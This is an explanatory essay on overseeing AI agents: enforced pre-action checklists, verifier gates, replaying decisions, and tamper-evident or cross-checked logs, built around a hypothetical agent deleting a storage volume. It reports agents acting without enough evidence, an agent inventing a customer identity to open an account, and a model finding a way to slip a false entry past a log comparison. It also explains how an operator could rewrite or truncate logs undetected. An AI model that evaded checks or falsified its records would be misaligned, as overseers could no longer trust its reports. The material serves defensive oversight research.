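                  free space will last until morning

  refused proposals:  none (recorded by harness)
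```

The harness can fill in each alternative's availability and source, and the refused proposals, while the agent supplies the reasons and the conditions for reconsidering. Software can test the conditions for reconsidering the old logs on every later run. Deleting those 45 GB would have brought the 2,000 GB pool down to just under 95% full, so the rejected option would have been enough if the target had been slightly looser.

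Writing down when to reconsider asking the administrator shows a gap in the agent's reasoning. A reply in the morning would have been too late only if the pool was going to fill up before then. The pool had 60 GB free, but the agent never measured how fast that space was shrinking. The original entry gave only a one-line reason, which did not prompt a reviewer to ask how fast the pool was filling.

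Suppose that an investigator resamples the decision the next day and adds the result:

```
15 Apr 10:20  resampled alternatives (added by investigator)
  start:     saved transcript after the check at 02:13:44,
             before the agent's reasoning
  samples:   30, same model version and settings
  result:    delete vol-17               24
             ask the administrator        5
             compress old logs            1
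             delete old logs              0
```

In this invented result, asking the administrator was a serious option. The agent chose it in 5 of 30 samples, which is consistent with a true probability of about 7% to 34%. The agent never named compressing the logs as an option. Deleting the logs did not appear in any sample, which could be because the agent always rejects deletion due to the logs' size, or because it mentioned deletion only to fill the field. Changing 45 GB to 200 GB in the saved transcript and sampling another 30 times would help show which explanation is right.

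## Requiring checks before an action

Entries about checks and rejected alternatives help whoever reads the log later, but by then vol-17 is gone. With a pre-action checklist, the harness holds a proposed action until every item on the list has an answer, and a bad answer can stop the action.

### From proposal to permission

Suppose the harness in the server example now enforces the company's three conditions for deleting a volume. When the agent proposes the deletion, the harness looks up the checklist for that tool, fills in the volume's name, and gets an answer to each item. It then applies a fixed rule, which here requires all three items to pass.

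```
14 Apr 02:14:07  proposed:  delete_volume(volume="vol-17")   held
  item 1:    no machine is using vol-17
             passed        (detached 2 Mar)
  item 2:    a snapshot newer than the last detachment exists
             failed        (newest snapshot: 23 Feb)
  item 3:    somebody has confirmed that it can be restored
             inconclusive  (test begun 24 Feb, no outcome on file)
  decision:  refused
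  message:   "item 2: newest snapshot 23 Feb, detached 2 Mar;
             item 3: restore test has no outcome"
```

Each item produces a check entry, shortened here, and the refusal is recorded as a refused proposal. If all three items had passed, the harness would have run the call. Instead, the agent receives the message and can revise its plan. It could take a new snapshot to satisfy item 2 and propose the deletion again. Item 3 needs a person, so the agent would have to contact the on-call administrator after all.

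Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, write the underlying rule as a formula:

Supported(a) ⇔ every r in R(a) is established before a

Here, a is an action and R(a) is the set of facts it requires. A fact may be true even if the agent has not established it. If an agent refunds a charge without looking it up, the refund may be correct, but the agent has no evidence for it. The evidence must also be about the object the agent is acting on. Reading that one charge was $49.99 does not establish the amount of another charge, even if the two are equal.

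The designer of a checklist has to decide what an unanswered item means. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model turned a phone company's troubleshooting policy into a checklist. When it wasn't explicitly told to treat undiscussed conditions as open, the model wrote the step "enable roaming" so that it looked settled unless the customer was travelling, even though nobody had asked. The designer also has to decide what happens if a check crashes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) let the action go ahead so that a bug would not block valid work, but refusing is the safer default for an irreversible deletion.

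### Who answers each item

| Answered by | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Is vol-17 attached to a machine? | The code tests the wrong condition or reads old data |
| A second model | Did the user ask for this deletion? | The model misreads the conversation |
| The acting model | Is this deletion necessary? | The model defends a choice it has already made |

When the acting model answers a checklist item in words, its answer is another rationale. The checklist fixes when the model answers and where the answer appears in the log, but "Backup confirmed: yes" is no better supported in a checklist than in a paragraph of reasoning. If the model runs a lookup to answer the item, the stored output is the evidence.

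Models can also audit their own reasoning before they commit to it. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAVER, a method in which a model writes four versions of its reasoning under different instructions, such as starting from the evidence or from assumptions. Software picks two that differ in structure. An auditing step then checks them for six kinds of fault, including circular reasoning and unsupported inferences. The model rewrites only the faulty steps, and the audit repeats for up to ten rounds.

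On questions that require combining facts from several documents, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.37 faults per piece of reasoning with SAVER and 1.98 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. However, the same auditing protocol guided the repairs and counted the faults, so part of the improvement may only show that the model met the protocol's criteria. Auditing hardly affected accuracy, as the model answered 43.7% of the questions exactly right with the full method and 43.8% without the auditing step. Yuan and colleagues tested only question answering and claim checking, so their results don't directly show whether self-auditing prevents harmful actions or helps an agent finish a task with tools.

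*Think Before You Act* compares checks run by code with checks run by a second model. Its gate, JevAct, intercepts calls that change data. Beforehand, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the written policy into short programs and yes-or-no questions. When the agent proposes a change, the programs test facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts. A separate model, Kev-27B, answers the questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation. The gate treats an answer as "no" only if Kev-27B gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. The gate returns a flagged proposal to the agent with the reason.

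With GPT-4.1 as the agent in a simulated airline's customer service, the components gave these results:

| Gate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without checking it | 50.0% |
| Second model only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and second model | 72.0% |

Code accounted for most of the gain. The figures come from a single run of 50 tasks, so the gap between the last two rows is only two tasks. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending back every change once raised the share of tasks completed in all three runs from 32% to 42%, the same as the full gate. That agent may simply have benefited from a second attempt.

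Neither code nor a model can catch a fault that no check covers. Of 101 incorrect calls in JevAct's development data, 42 failed none of the questions, because the questions covered the company's policy but not what the customer wanted.

### Checking commands and file edits with code

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how well code can check two common actions of coding agents, running shell commands and editing files.

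Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands for 482 installed tools from a public collection of examples written by people. He altered them to produce 7,944 invalid commands, split equally among four faults: a program that does not exist, broken syntax, a false long option (such as `--fast`) and a false short option (such as `-q`). Before a command runs, the checker passes it to the shell's own parser, checks whether the program exists, and compares the options with those in the tool's help text. If it cannot extract any options from that text, it lets the command through.

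| Tests | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
| These and long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All tests, ignoring one ambiguous type of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |
| All tests | 95.8% | 10.0% |

All 198 false alarms concerned real options that the checker had failed to find in the help text. Some of the other figures depend on how Althoubi built the benchmark. The first row is exactly 50% because half of the invalid commands had one of those two faults. In the third row, ignoring the ambiguous options misses no planted errors because none was of that type.

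The benchmark's mix of commands also makes the flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. Four-fifths of the commands were invalid, so 97.5% of the flags were right. A competent agent would probably make far fewer such errors. If 5% of 10,000 commands were invalid, the full set of tests would give:

- correct flags: 500 × 0.958 = 479
- false flags: 9,500 × 0.10 = 950
- share of flags that are correct: 479 / (479 + 950) = 33.5%

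Only about one in three flagged commands would actually be invalid. An agent that stopped at each flag would lose time mostly on valid commands, and a person reviewing the flags might start approving commands unread. Althoubi therefore lets the syntax and program-name tests block a command, but treats an unknown option only as a warning. The blocking tests raised no false alarms on the benchmark, so their flags would be just as reliable if fewer commands were wrong. They can still be wrong in use, for example when a command is a shortcut the user has defined in the shell.

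The checks took a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command once the checker had read a tool's help text. That first reading took 2.85 seconds at the 95th percentile.

Althoubi tested file edits using 640 changes to 224 Python files, and defined the correct result of each change in advance. He wrote each change in several formats, then altered the files as another edit might, for example by inserting a line near the top or changing the indentation. An edit that no longer fitted could fail with an error, which the agent can act on, or change the wrong part of the file without an error (a silent failure).

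| How the edit identifies its place | Correct after the file changed | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Quoted code, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted code, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted code, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff (changed lines with their neighbours) | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |

Edits that identified a function by name changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files contained two functions with the same name. Approximate matching was riskier when one edit changed several places, failing silently in 39.3% of trials.

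Althoubi also built a stricter method that refuses an edit unless it finds one clearly best match. It failed silently once in 8,320 trials, but after a file had changed, it applied only 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for approximate matching. Retrying the refused edits is usually worthwhile if nothing later would detect a corrupted file, but not if a thorough set of tests would.

These checks establish only that an action can run as written. `delete_volume(volume="vol-17")` is well formed and names a real volume, so they would allow it. The study also provides little evidence about the errors real agents make. Althoubi tried 42 commands and 9 edits that a Claude model had written, and all of them were valid.

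### Safety and finished tasks

A check needs the organisation's rules to determine whether a correctly formatted action is allowed. Reddy and colleagues wrote four such checks for a simulated airline whose tools carry out any correctly formatted change, even one that the airline's policy forbids. Without the checks, 78% of failures by GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, left wrong data behind and triggered no tool error.

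The checks raised the share of tasks completed from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test. Safety and task completion improved together because a forbidden change often made the task fail. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them.

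The checks varied greatly in quality. One blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly. Another blocked 42 baggage changes, 40 of them by mistake. Both were ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, but the baggage check encoded its rule badly. In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules, extra checks did not help, and a bug in the checks blocked some corrected attempts.

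In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) obtained much less encouraging results. They ran two small models on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, three times each. In the plain version, the model's tool calls ran immediately. In the version with a policy verifier, the same model filled three roles: planning, proposing an action and checking the proposal against the policy. A separate audit then determined whether the model had broken a rule in each completed task, such as by changing an order before confirming the customer's identity.

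| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed without a violation, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed without a violation, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the proposals that broke the rules, yet hardly any tasks ended both complete and compliant, mainly because the model invented identifiers. In one run without the verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent completed the task on an account it had no right to open. The audit found identifiers without a source in 93.7% of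 this model's retail runs, so the 94.1% probably covers only violations the verifier could recognise. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier reading text struggles to tell where an identifier came from, and recommend code that accepts an identifier only if it appeared in an earlier tool result.

Rates of safe completion were as low or lower without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause them. The experiment shows that a small model reviewing its own proposals adds little safety, but it is weak evidence about checks that run as code. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, notes that the finding rests on this one study and gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest grade of certainty.

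JevAct mostly improved task completion. On simulated telephone support, where agents tend to give up too early, the gate also checked for untried troubleshooting steps before the agent transferred the customer to a person. All eight agents improved, and the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed in all three runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. But the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. On the airline tasks, four of six agents became more consistent and two became less consistent. *Think Before You Act* does not count policy violations separately, so these figures do not show how many forbidden actions got through. Some could get through, because the gate lets the next proposal pass unchecked after one or two revisions.

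### Why refusals can cost more on long tasks

The more actions a task needs, the more chances a checklist has to refuse a valid one. Suppose that it wrongly refuses a fraction f of valid actions and that the agent recovers from a fraction r of those refusals. If the refusals are independent, the probability that a task with n checked actions survives them all is:

(1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ

With f = 2% and r = 50%, the probability is 95% for 5 actions, 82% for 20 and 37% for 100. A late refusal can also leave more work half done. For example, if an agent cancels a flight and then cannot book the replacement, the customer is worse off than if the agent had been refused at the start.

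Some evidence suggests that refusals and other setbacks add up. In the runs with a verifier in Sah and colleagues' study, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong, 18.7% after a refusal, 13.1% after a tool error and 7.7% after both. The last figure is slightly below the 10.5% that adding the two separate losses would predict. However, harder tasks probably cause more refusals and more errors, so the refusals may not have caused the whole difference. The study also varied the number of turns allowed rather than task length. In a separate retail test, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased completion from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it further, to as many as 80, brought no more improvement.

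A more informative refusal may help an agent recover. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), telling coding agents that had delivered faulty work only that verification had failed raised their success rates by 1 to 22 percentage points. Telling them once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. The refusal for vol-17 should therefore give the two dates, as in the example, and not just "denied".

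Systems also differ in how they handle repeated rejections. JevAct and the verifier of Sah and colleagues eventually let a proposal through. *VReAct* (2026) describes a design that stops after a fixed number of rejections and reports which level of checking failed. Stopping loses little if the agent was stuck anyway. In 28 of Sah and colleagues' runs, the verifier refused three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those runs completed the task.

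### Surgical checklists

Surgery has a longer record of what required checks achieve. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 operations before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

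Ontario then made checklists a general requirement. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with the odds of death falling by up to about a fifth, but not by half.

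Neither study had a control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have affected both results. In the eight-hospital study, the staff also knew that researchers were observing them. But the two groups of hospitals introduced the checklist differently. In the eight hospitals, local teams trained the staff, and the researchers measured whether staff carried out six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. The Ontario hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but that may only mean somebody filled in the form.

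For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and colleagues watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed full compliance with the part of the checklist before the incision. The staff left at least one item incomplete in every operation.

A checklist is in real use if its items change what people do and a bad answer can delay the operation. A form that somebody fills in from memory at the end of the day does neither. Agents don't get tired of checklists, but a model can write "yes" 19 times even more easily than a surgeon can. A company can look for box-ticking by counting how often each item fails. If the snapshot item has passed 5,000 times in a row, every volume may have had a recent snapshot, or the check may be unable to fail. The company can find out which by proposing the deletion of a test volume that has no snapshot and seeing whether the item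 fails.

### Whether agents heed their checks

When the harness enforces a check, the agent cannot ignore the result. But many checks only give the agent information, and the agent decides what to do with it.

Coding agents often overlook information that their own checks could provide. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They identified when each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state and ran the official tests on it. They then compared the results with the agent's own later checks. The agents ran these checks after doing the work, not before an irreversible action.

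The agents checked their solution 99.5% of the time, but their checks revealed a fault in only 61.4% of the wrong solutions. The agents repaired about half of those. When the checks showed no fault, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time. Checking was still worthwhile, since the agents' success rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one.

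Lin and colleagues tested how AI agents move from gathering evidence to acting in 656 simulated cases, including refunds and healthcare administration. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, judged 97.7% of fixed proposals correctly when it only had to allow, block or defer them. When it had to gather the evidence itself and then take a single action, it succeeded in 60.3% of cases. Agents often stopped investigating too soon or acted before establishing the necessary facts. Once they had the evidence, they usually carried out single actions correctly. But when the researchers altered the evidence, some agents retrieved the relevant information and still acted without decisive support.

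### Replaying a decision with one result reversed

A company can test directly whether an agent heeds a particular check. An investigator restores the transcript to the moment just after the check, reverses the result, and lets the model continue without really executing its actions. For vol-17, the lookup would report that a machine is using the volume. The investigator repeats this many times, does the same with the original result, and compares how often the agent proposes the deletion:

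effect of the check = P(delete | not in use) − P(delete | in use)

Suppose the agent proposes the deletion in 24 of 30 replays with the check's original result. If it proposes the deletion in only 2 of 30 replays with the result reversed, the check strongly affects its decision. If it still proposes the deletion in 23 of 30, the check has little or no influence, although samples of this size could miss an effect of 20 percentage points.

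The altered transcript has to be consistent, because the agent may reasonably distrust the new result if another line still shows that the volume was detached on 2 March. If the agent repeats the lookup, the harness must return the reversed answer again. The reversed result should also be a reason to change the decision. An agent may have a good reason to ignore a reversed result about old logs, but a result showing that the volume is in use should stop the deletion because company policy forbids deleting a volume in use.

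The replay with the original result is an essential control because a model may decide differently the second time by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar control when it replaces one action in a failed run to find the cause of the failure. Before changing anything, it also confirms that the replayed steps reproduce the original observations exactly. Some logs lack the information needed for a replay. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists six conditions a record must meet before anyone can replay a decision, and scores logs against them without running any replays.

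Several experiments come close to the reversed-result test. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models fill in a structured record, such as a checklist, and then make a decision that followed from it by a fixed rule. They then changed an entry and asked for the decision again. On a fact-checking task, an average of 72% of the models' original decisions matched their checklists, but only 49% matched both before and after the change. On a task that involved tracing a short program, the same two figures for the largest model were 74% and 16%.

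Ignoring a changed entry is sometimes sensible, since a model that can read the program may notice that the altered trace is wrong and work out the correct output itself. But someone who corrects a checklist item cannot assume that the model's decision will reflect the correction. This problem largely disappeared when the models passed their checklist to a program that computed the decision, which supports letting code apply the final rule even when a model has answered some of the items.

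*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) describes a way to replace a single tool result with a false one for models that work with images. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) changes one value in an agent's first tool call to see how the error spreads. None of these experiments appears to reverse the result of one safety check in a recorded decision about a consequential action. Such a test would need little more than the saved transcript, access to the same model and a harness that can return false results.

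An agent could pass the test and still have poor judgement. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a prediction model as a tool and found that they tended to adopt its answer instead of weighing it against other evidence. The more capable agents did so more often. An agent like that would stop when a lookup reported vol-17 was in use, but it would also delete the volume if a faulty lookup reported it was free.

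## Detecting altered, missing and false entries

Rerunning a check or replaying a decision is only useful if the log is accurate. Suppose the owner of the data on vol-17 complains, and somebody wants the deletion to look justified. That person could change the snapshot's date in the log from 23 February to 3 March, or delete the entry. The harness could also have written the wrong date in the first place. The usual cryptographic protections can expose the changed date and some deletions, but they can't reveal that an entry was false from the start or was never written.

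### Hashes, chains and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. To protect a sequence of log entries, software can link them in a hash chain. For entry eᵢ, it computes

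hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, || joins two texts end to end, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. Each hash is computed using the previous one, so it also depends on every earlier entry.

The table applies this to three entries from the server example, with invented hashes of four characters.

| i | Entry | Stored hash | Hash if the date becomes 3 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Snapshot of vol-17: taken 23 Feb | 7c1e | e83d |
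| 2 | Rejected: ask the on-call administrator | b204 | 40a7 |
| 3 | Delete vol-17: ok | 59fa | d16b |

If someone changes only the date, a verifier recomputes the first hash and gets e83d, which doesn't match the 7c1e in the log. To hide the edit, the person has to replace all three stored hashes with those in the last column. A computer can do this in almost no time, because the hash function is public and needs no secret. A hash chain alone therefore doesn't stop someone who can rewrite the whole file from hiding a change.

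A digital signature is made with a secret private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes a format that combines signatures with a hash chain. In its worked example, changing the user's name from "alice" to "mallory" in the first entry makes the signature on line 1 invalid and breaks the link on line 2. Someone without the private key cannot produce the new signatures needed to hide the change.

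But the company that runs the agent often holds the key, so it can change the date, rebuild the chain and sign everything again, and the new log will pass every test. The company can also remove entries from the end, since the first two entries in the table form a valid chain without the third. Sahu acknowledges both limits.

A checkpoint held by another party closes these gaps. Suppose that at 02:15 the harness sends an outside auditor the number of entries, 3, and the last hash, 59fa. If the operator later rebuilds the chain with the new date, the last hash will be d16b. If the operator removes the deletion entry, only two entries will remain. Either way, the log will no longer match the checkpoint. The auditor stores only a few dozen bytes and never receives the entries. An entry is protected only once a checkpoint that covers it leaves the operator's control, so with hourly checkpoints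 the operator has up to an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of agent logs on four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains and signatures. The level does not depend on who holds the signing key or whether an outsider has a checkpoint, so a log that its operator can rewrite could still reach the top level.

### Intact logs with missing entries

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them, and it is complete if it contains everything it should. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that stores checkpoints of agents' logs on a blockchain, explicitly does not aim for completeness, because it can protect only events that reach it. If an entry was never written, the hash chain has no gap to show that it is missing.

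A log can lose entries by accident and still pass verification. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead and adds each decision to a hash chain in a database. With one optional setting, the database confirms that it has saved an entry slightly before the entry reaches the disk. Shaw crashed the database in five runs with this setting. Each run lost at least one decision that the service had already sent out, seven in total, and every chain still verified. If an agent had issued a refund because one of those decisions approved it, the log would not have contained the approval.

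Normally, the service answers only after the entry is safely on disk, and returns an error if it cannot save it. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes, network failures and full storage, Shaw found that every decision a client received was in the chain. The chain also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client had stopped waiting. Because the service writes the entry first, the chain can contain an approval for an action that never ran. To confirm that the deletion took place, a reviewer would need another record, written after the action.

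Harnesses also leave events out of their logs when working as designed. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one similar fault left tool calls out of the log in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

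Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to another harness, aider, and made aider falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't written. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after aider wrote them.

### A second record

Dai and colleagues placed a separate recorder where the harness contacts the model and where it acts on its surroundings, because every harness has to do both. The recorder kept a ledger of each message between the harness and the model, each process that started and each file that changed. The harness could not write to this ledger or reach the model by another route. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's own log. An item found only in the ledger was omitted from the log, and an item found only in the log was invented or rewritten.

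For the main test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 logs from runs with GPT-5.5. They copied 66 of them and made one careful change in each copy. The comparison found 64 of the 66 changes and reported no invented or rewritten entries in the 84 originals. It correctly reported missing tool calls in 15 originals, where SWE-agent had dropped them.

The method assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. To test this, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls, which a company that rewrote its ledger could not have changed. The copies matched the ledger exactly.

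A model that knew the comparison rules found one weakness, which let it add a false entry by repeating a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log. A one-line change stopped this but caused false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

Few companies have such a ledger. Dai and colleagues used language models to search the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. But other systems an agent uses often keep logs already, which can serve the same purpose.

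### The external-email case

In the email example from Zhao, three systems keep separate logs. The agent logs its actions, the authorization server logs each permission, and the mail gateway logs each delivery. The firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" is too vague to check against them. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if someone has specified four things before reading any records:

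- the policy and its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
- the records needed, who writes them and how the auditor can obtain them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

Zhao's rewritten claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The policy requires each email to have a permission that names the recipient and gives the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved that permission before the agent sent the email.

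The claim is contradicted if the records establish a single violation. It is supported if there is evidence that the records cover every such email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. Zhao works through five states of the evidence:

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Claim undecidable: a configuration does not record any emails |
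| For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server logged the approval three seconds before the agent sent it | This email complied, but the claim still depends on the others |
| For another, the agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, and the server's complete log has no permission | Claim contradicted |
| For a third, the agent's log names no permission, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
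| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

None of the five states supports the claim. One unapproved email is enough to contradict it, but supporting it would require matching every delivery in March.

The second and third emails in the table show why the server's log has to be complete before a missing permission counts as a violation. Somebody may well have approved the email during the lost hour. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

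The last state is the most useful for judging signed logs, because the agent's log passes every cryptographic test but lacks an email that appears in the gateway's log. Comparing the two logs reveals the missing entry but doesn't explain it. The agent may have sent the email by an unlogged route, the entry may have been lost from its log, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had also logged which program sent each email, the auditor could probably have determined which of these happened.

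### Three necessary conditions

Zhao proves that no sound rule can return "supported" unless three conditions hold:

- **Coverage.** Records outside the agent's control would reveal any action that broke the policy.
- **Authorization.** Such records show that a person approved each action with its particular details, here the recipient and the attachment.
- **Completeness beyond integrity.** The evidence that nothing is missing comes from somewhere other than signatures, hash chains or checkpoints on the agent's own entries.

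The proofs compare two possible histories. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with permission. In the other, it also sends c without permission and leaves c out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only correct verdict is "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't change this, because the signatures are identical too.

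The proofs rest on a simplified model in which the agent and the team that runs it may omit actions from their records but never invent any. In this model, the gateway and the authorization server accurately record what passes through them, and the agent's team cannot alter those records. An approval from a signed-in account is also assumed to come from the account's holder.

Harnesses can invent entries, as the aider experiment showed. This possibility only adds more histories that fit the same log, so it can't justify a "supported" verdict that was otherwise unjustified. But it weakens a "contradicted" verdict if the agent's own entry is the only evidence that an action took place. A faulty gateway would be a bigger problem, because the whole method depends on it. Meeting the method's conditions also doesn't guarantee that the auditor will catch every violation. If the agent can send email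 without going through the gateway, all three logs may match even though a violation occurred. Zhao has not tried the method on real records.

### Estimating how many actions are missing

Numbering log entries can reveal that one is missing without a second log. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders at five points, including tool calls and messages between agents. The recorders number their entries in order, so if an auditor receives entries 41, 42 and 44, entry 43 is missing. Numbering doesn't reveal an action that bypasses the recorder, because that action never gets a number.

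When several programs act without a shared numbering, Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, uses capture-recapture, a method better known from counting wild animals. Suppose that log A contains 80 actions, log B contains 50, and 40 appear in both. B therefore caught half of the actions in A. If it also caught half of all actions, the total is

N = (80 × 50) / 40 = 100

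The two logs together contain 90 different actions, so about 10 are in neither.

Theodoro tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the software that collects the logs. The estimate's 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of the 277 runs that remained after 23 were excluded for integrity problems. This result required comparing the ordinary logs with the final state of the system the agents had changed. Without that comparison, the interval contained the true total in only 10 runs.

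The method assumes that an action missing from one log is no more likely than others to be missing from the next. When this is false, the estimate can fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not reveal. The interval then contained the true total only 18.7% of the time, and it was hardly any wider than before. The estimate could alert a company that its logs are losing actions, but it would help little in a dispute about one volume because it does not identify the missing actions.

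### Receipts from the receiving service

A receipt is a small signed record that a particular action occurred. Its value depends largely on who signs it. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) places an attestation layer between the agent and its tools. For each call, the layer signs a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and result, and the time. In Sahu's format, a component beside the agent also signs the receipts. These designs make it harder for the agent to falsify its history, but an operator who controls the signing key could still do so.

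Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, instead has the service that receives the call sign the receipt. The protocol, called Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent's owner issues an access token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The issuer signs the token, so nobody can substitute another key.
2. The agent presents the token when it calls a service, which carries out or refuses the request.
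3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it.
4. The service publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log. Independent witnesses sign the state of this log, so that its operator cannot quietly rewrite it.
5. The owner finds the receipts by searching for the token's hash, then verifies and decrypts them.

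Someone who steals a service's key can forge receipts and backdate them. Sello therefore uses the time the public log accepted a receipt, which the thief does not control, to decide whether the receipt came before the owner revoked the key.

In the server example, the storage system would sign a receipt for each lookup and for the deletion. If the agent's team then changed 23 February to 3 March, the hash in the receipt for the snapshot lookup would no longer match the output. The receipts would offer much less protection if the same administrator controlled both systems and their keys.

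Receipts can still be missing. An agent that avoids participating services produces none, and a service could collude with the operator. The public log might also return only ten of twenty matching receipts. Those ten would verify, and the owner would not know about the rest. Querying several independent logs, or downloading a whole log and searching it locally, would reduce that risk. Figuera also reports that no services have adopted Sello, since they have little reason to issue receipts for somebody else's agent.

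### The draft Agent Audit Trail

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' logs. Each record identifies the agent, its version, the session, the type of action and the outcome, and includes the hash of the previous record. Signatures are optional. The last record of a session should contain the number of records and a hash that covers the session. Sharif recommends storing this hash in a separate system as a checkpoint.

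Each record must also state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. The software must record a refusal beforehand, because an entry written later would not show that anything had blocked the action. The draft lets an agent with no verified identity, or only a self-issued one, keep its own log. For other agents, it recommends a separate recorder such as a gateway.

The format can hold only some of the material in the proposal. It has a dedicated field for one check, the screening of a payment against a sanctions list, which records the provider, the time, the result and the version of the list. For other tool calls, it stores hashes of the inputs and outputs instead of the originals, to protect personal data. A reviewer could read "23 Feb" in the output of the snapshot lookup only if the company had kept a copy elsewhere. The hashes could then confirm that the copy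 was genuine.

The draft records alternatives in less detail. It has an optional field for the number of alternatives the agent considered. In its example of a £500 payment, this field contains the number 2, but nothing identifies the two options. The agent's reasoning appears only as an optional hash.

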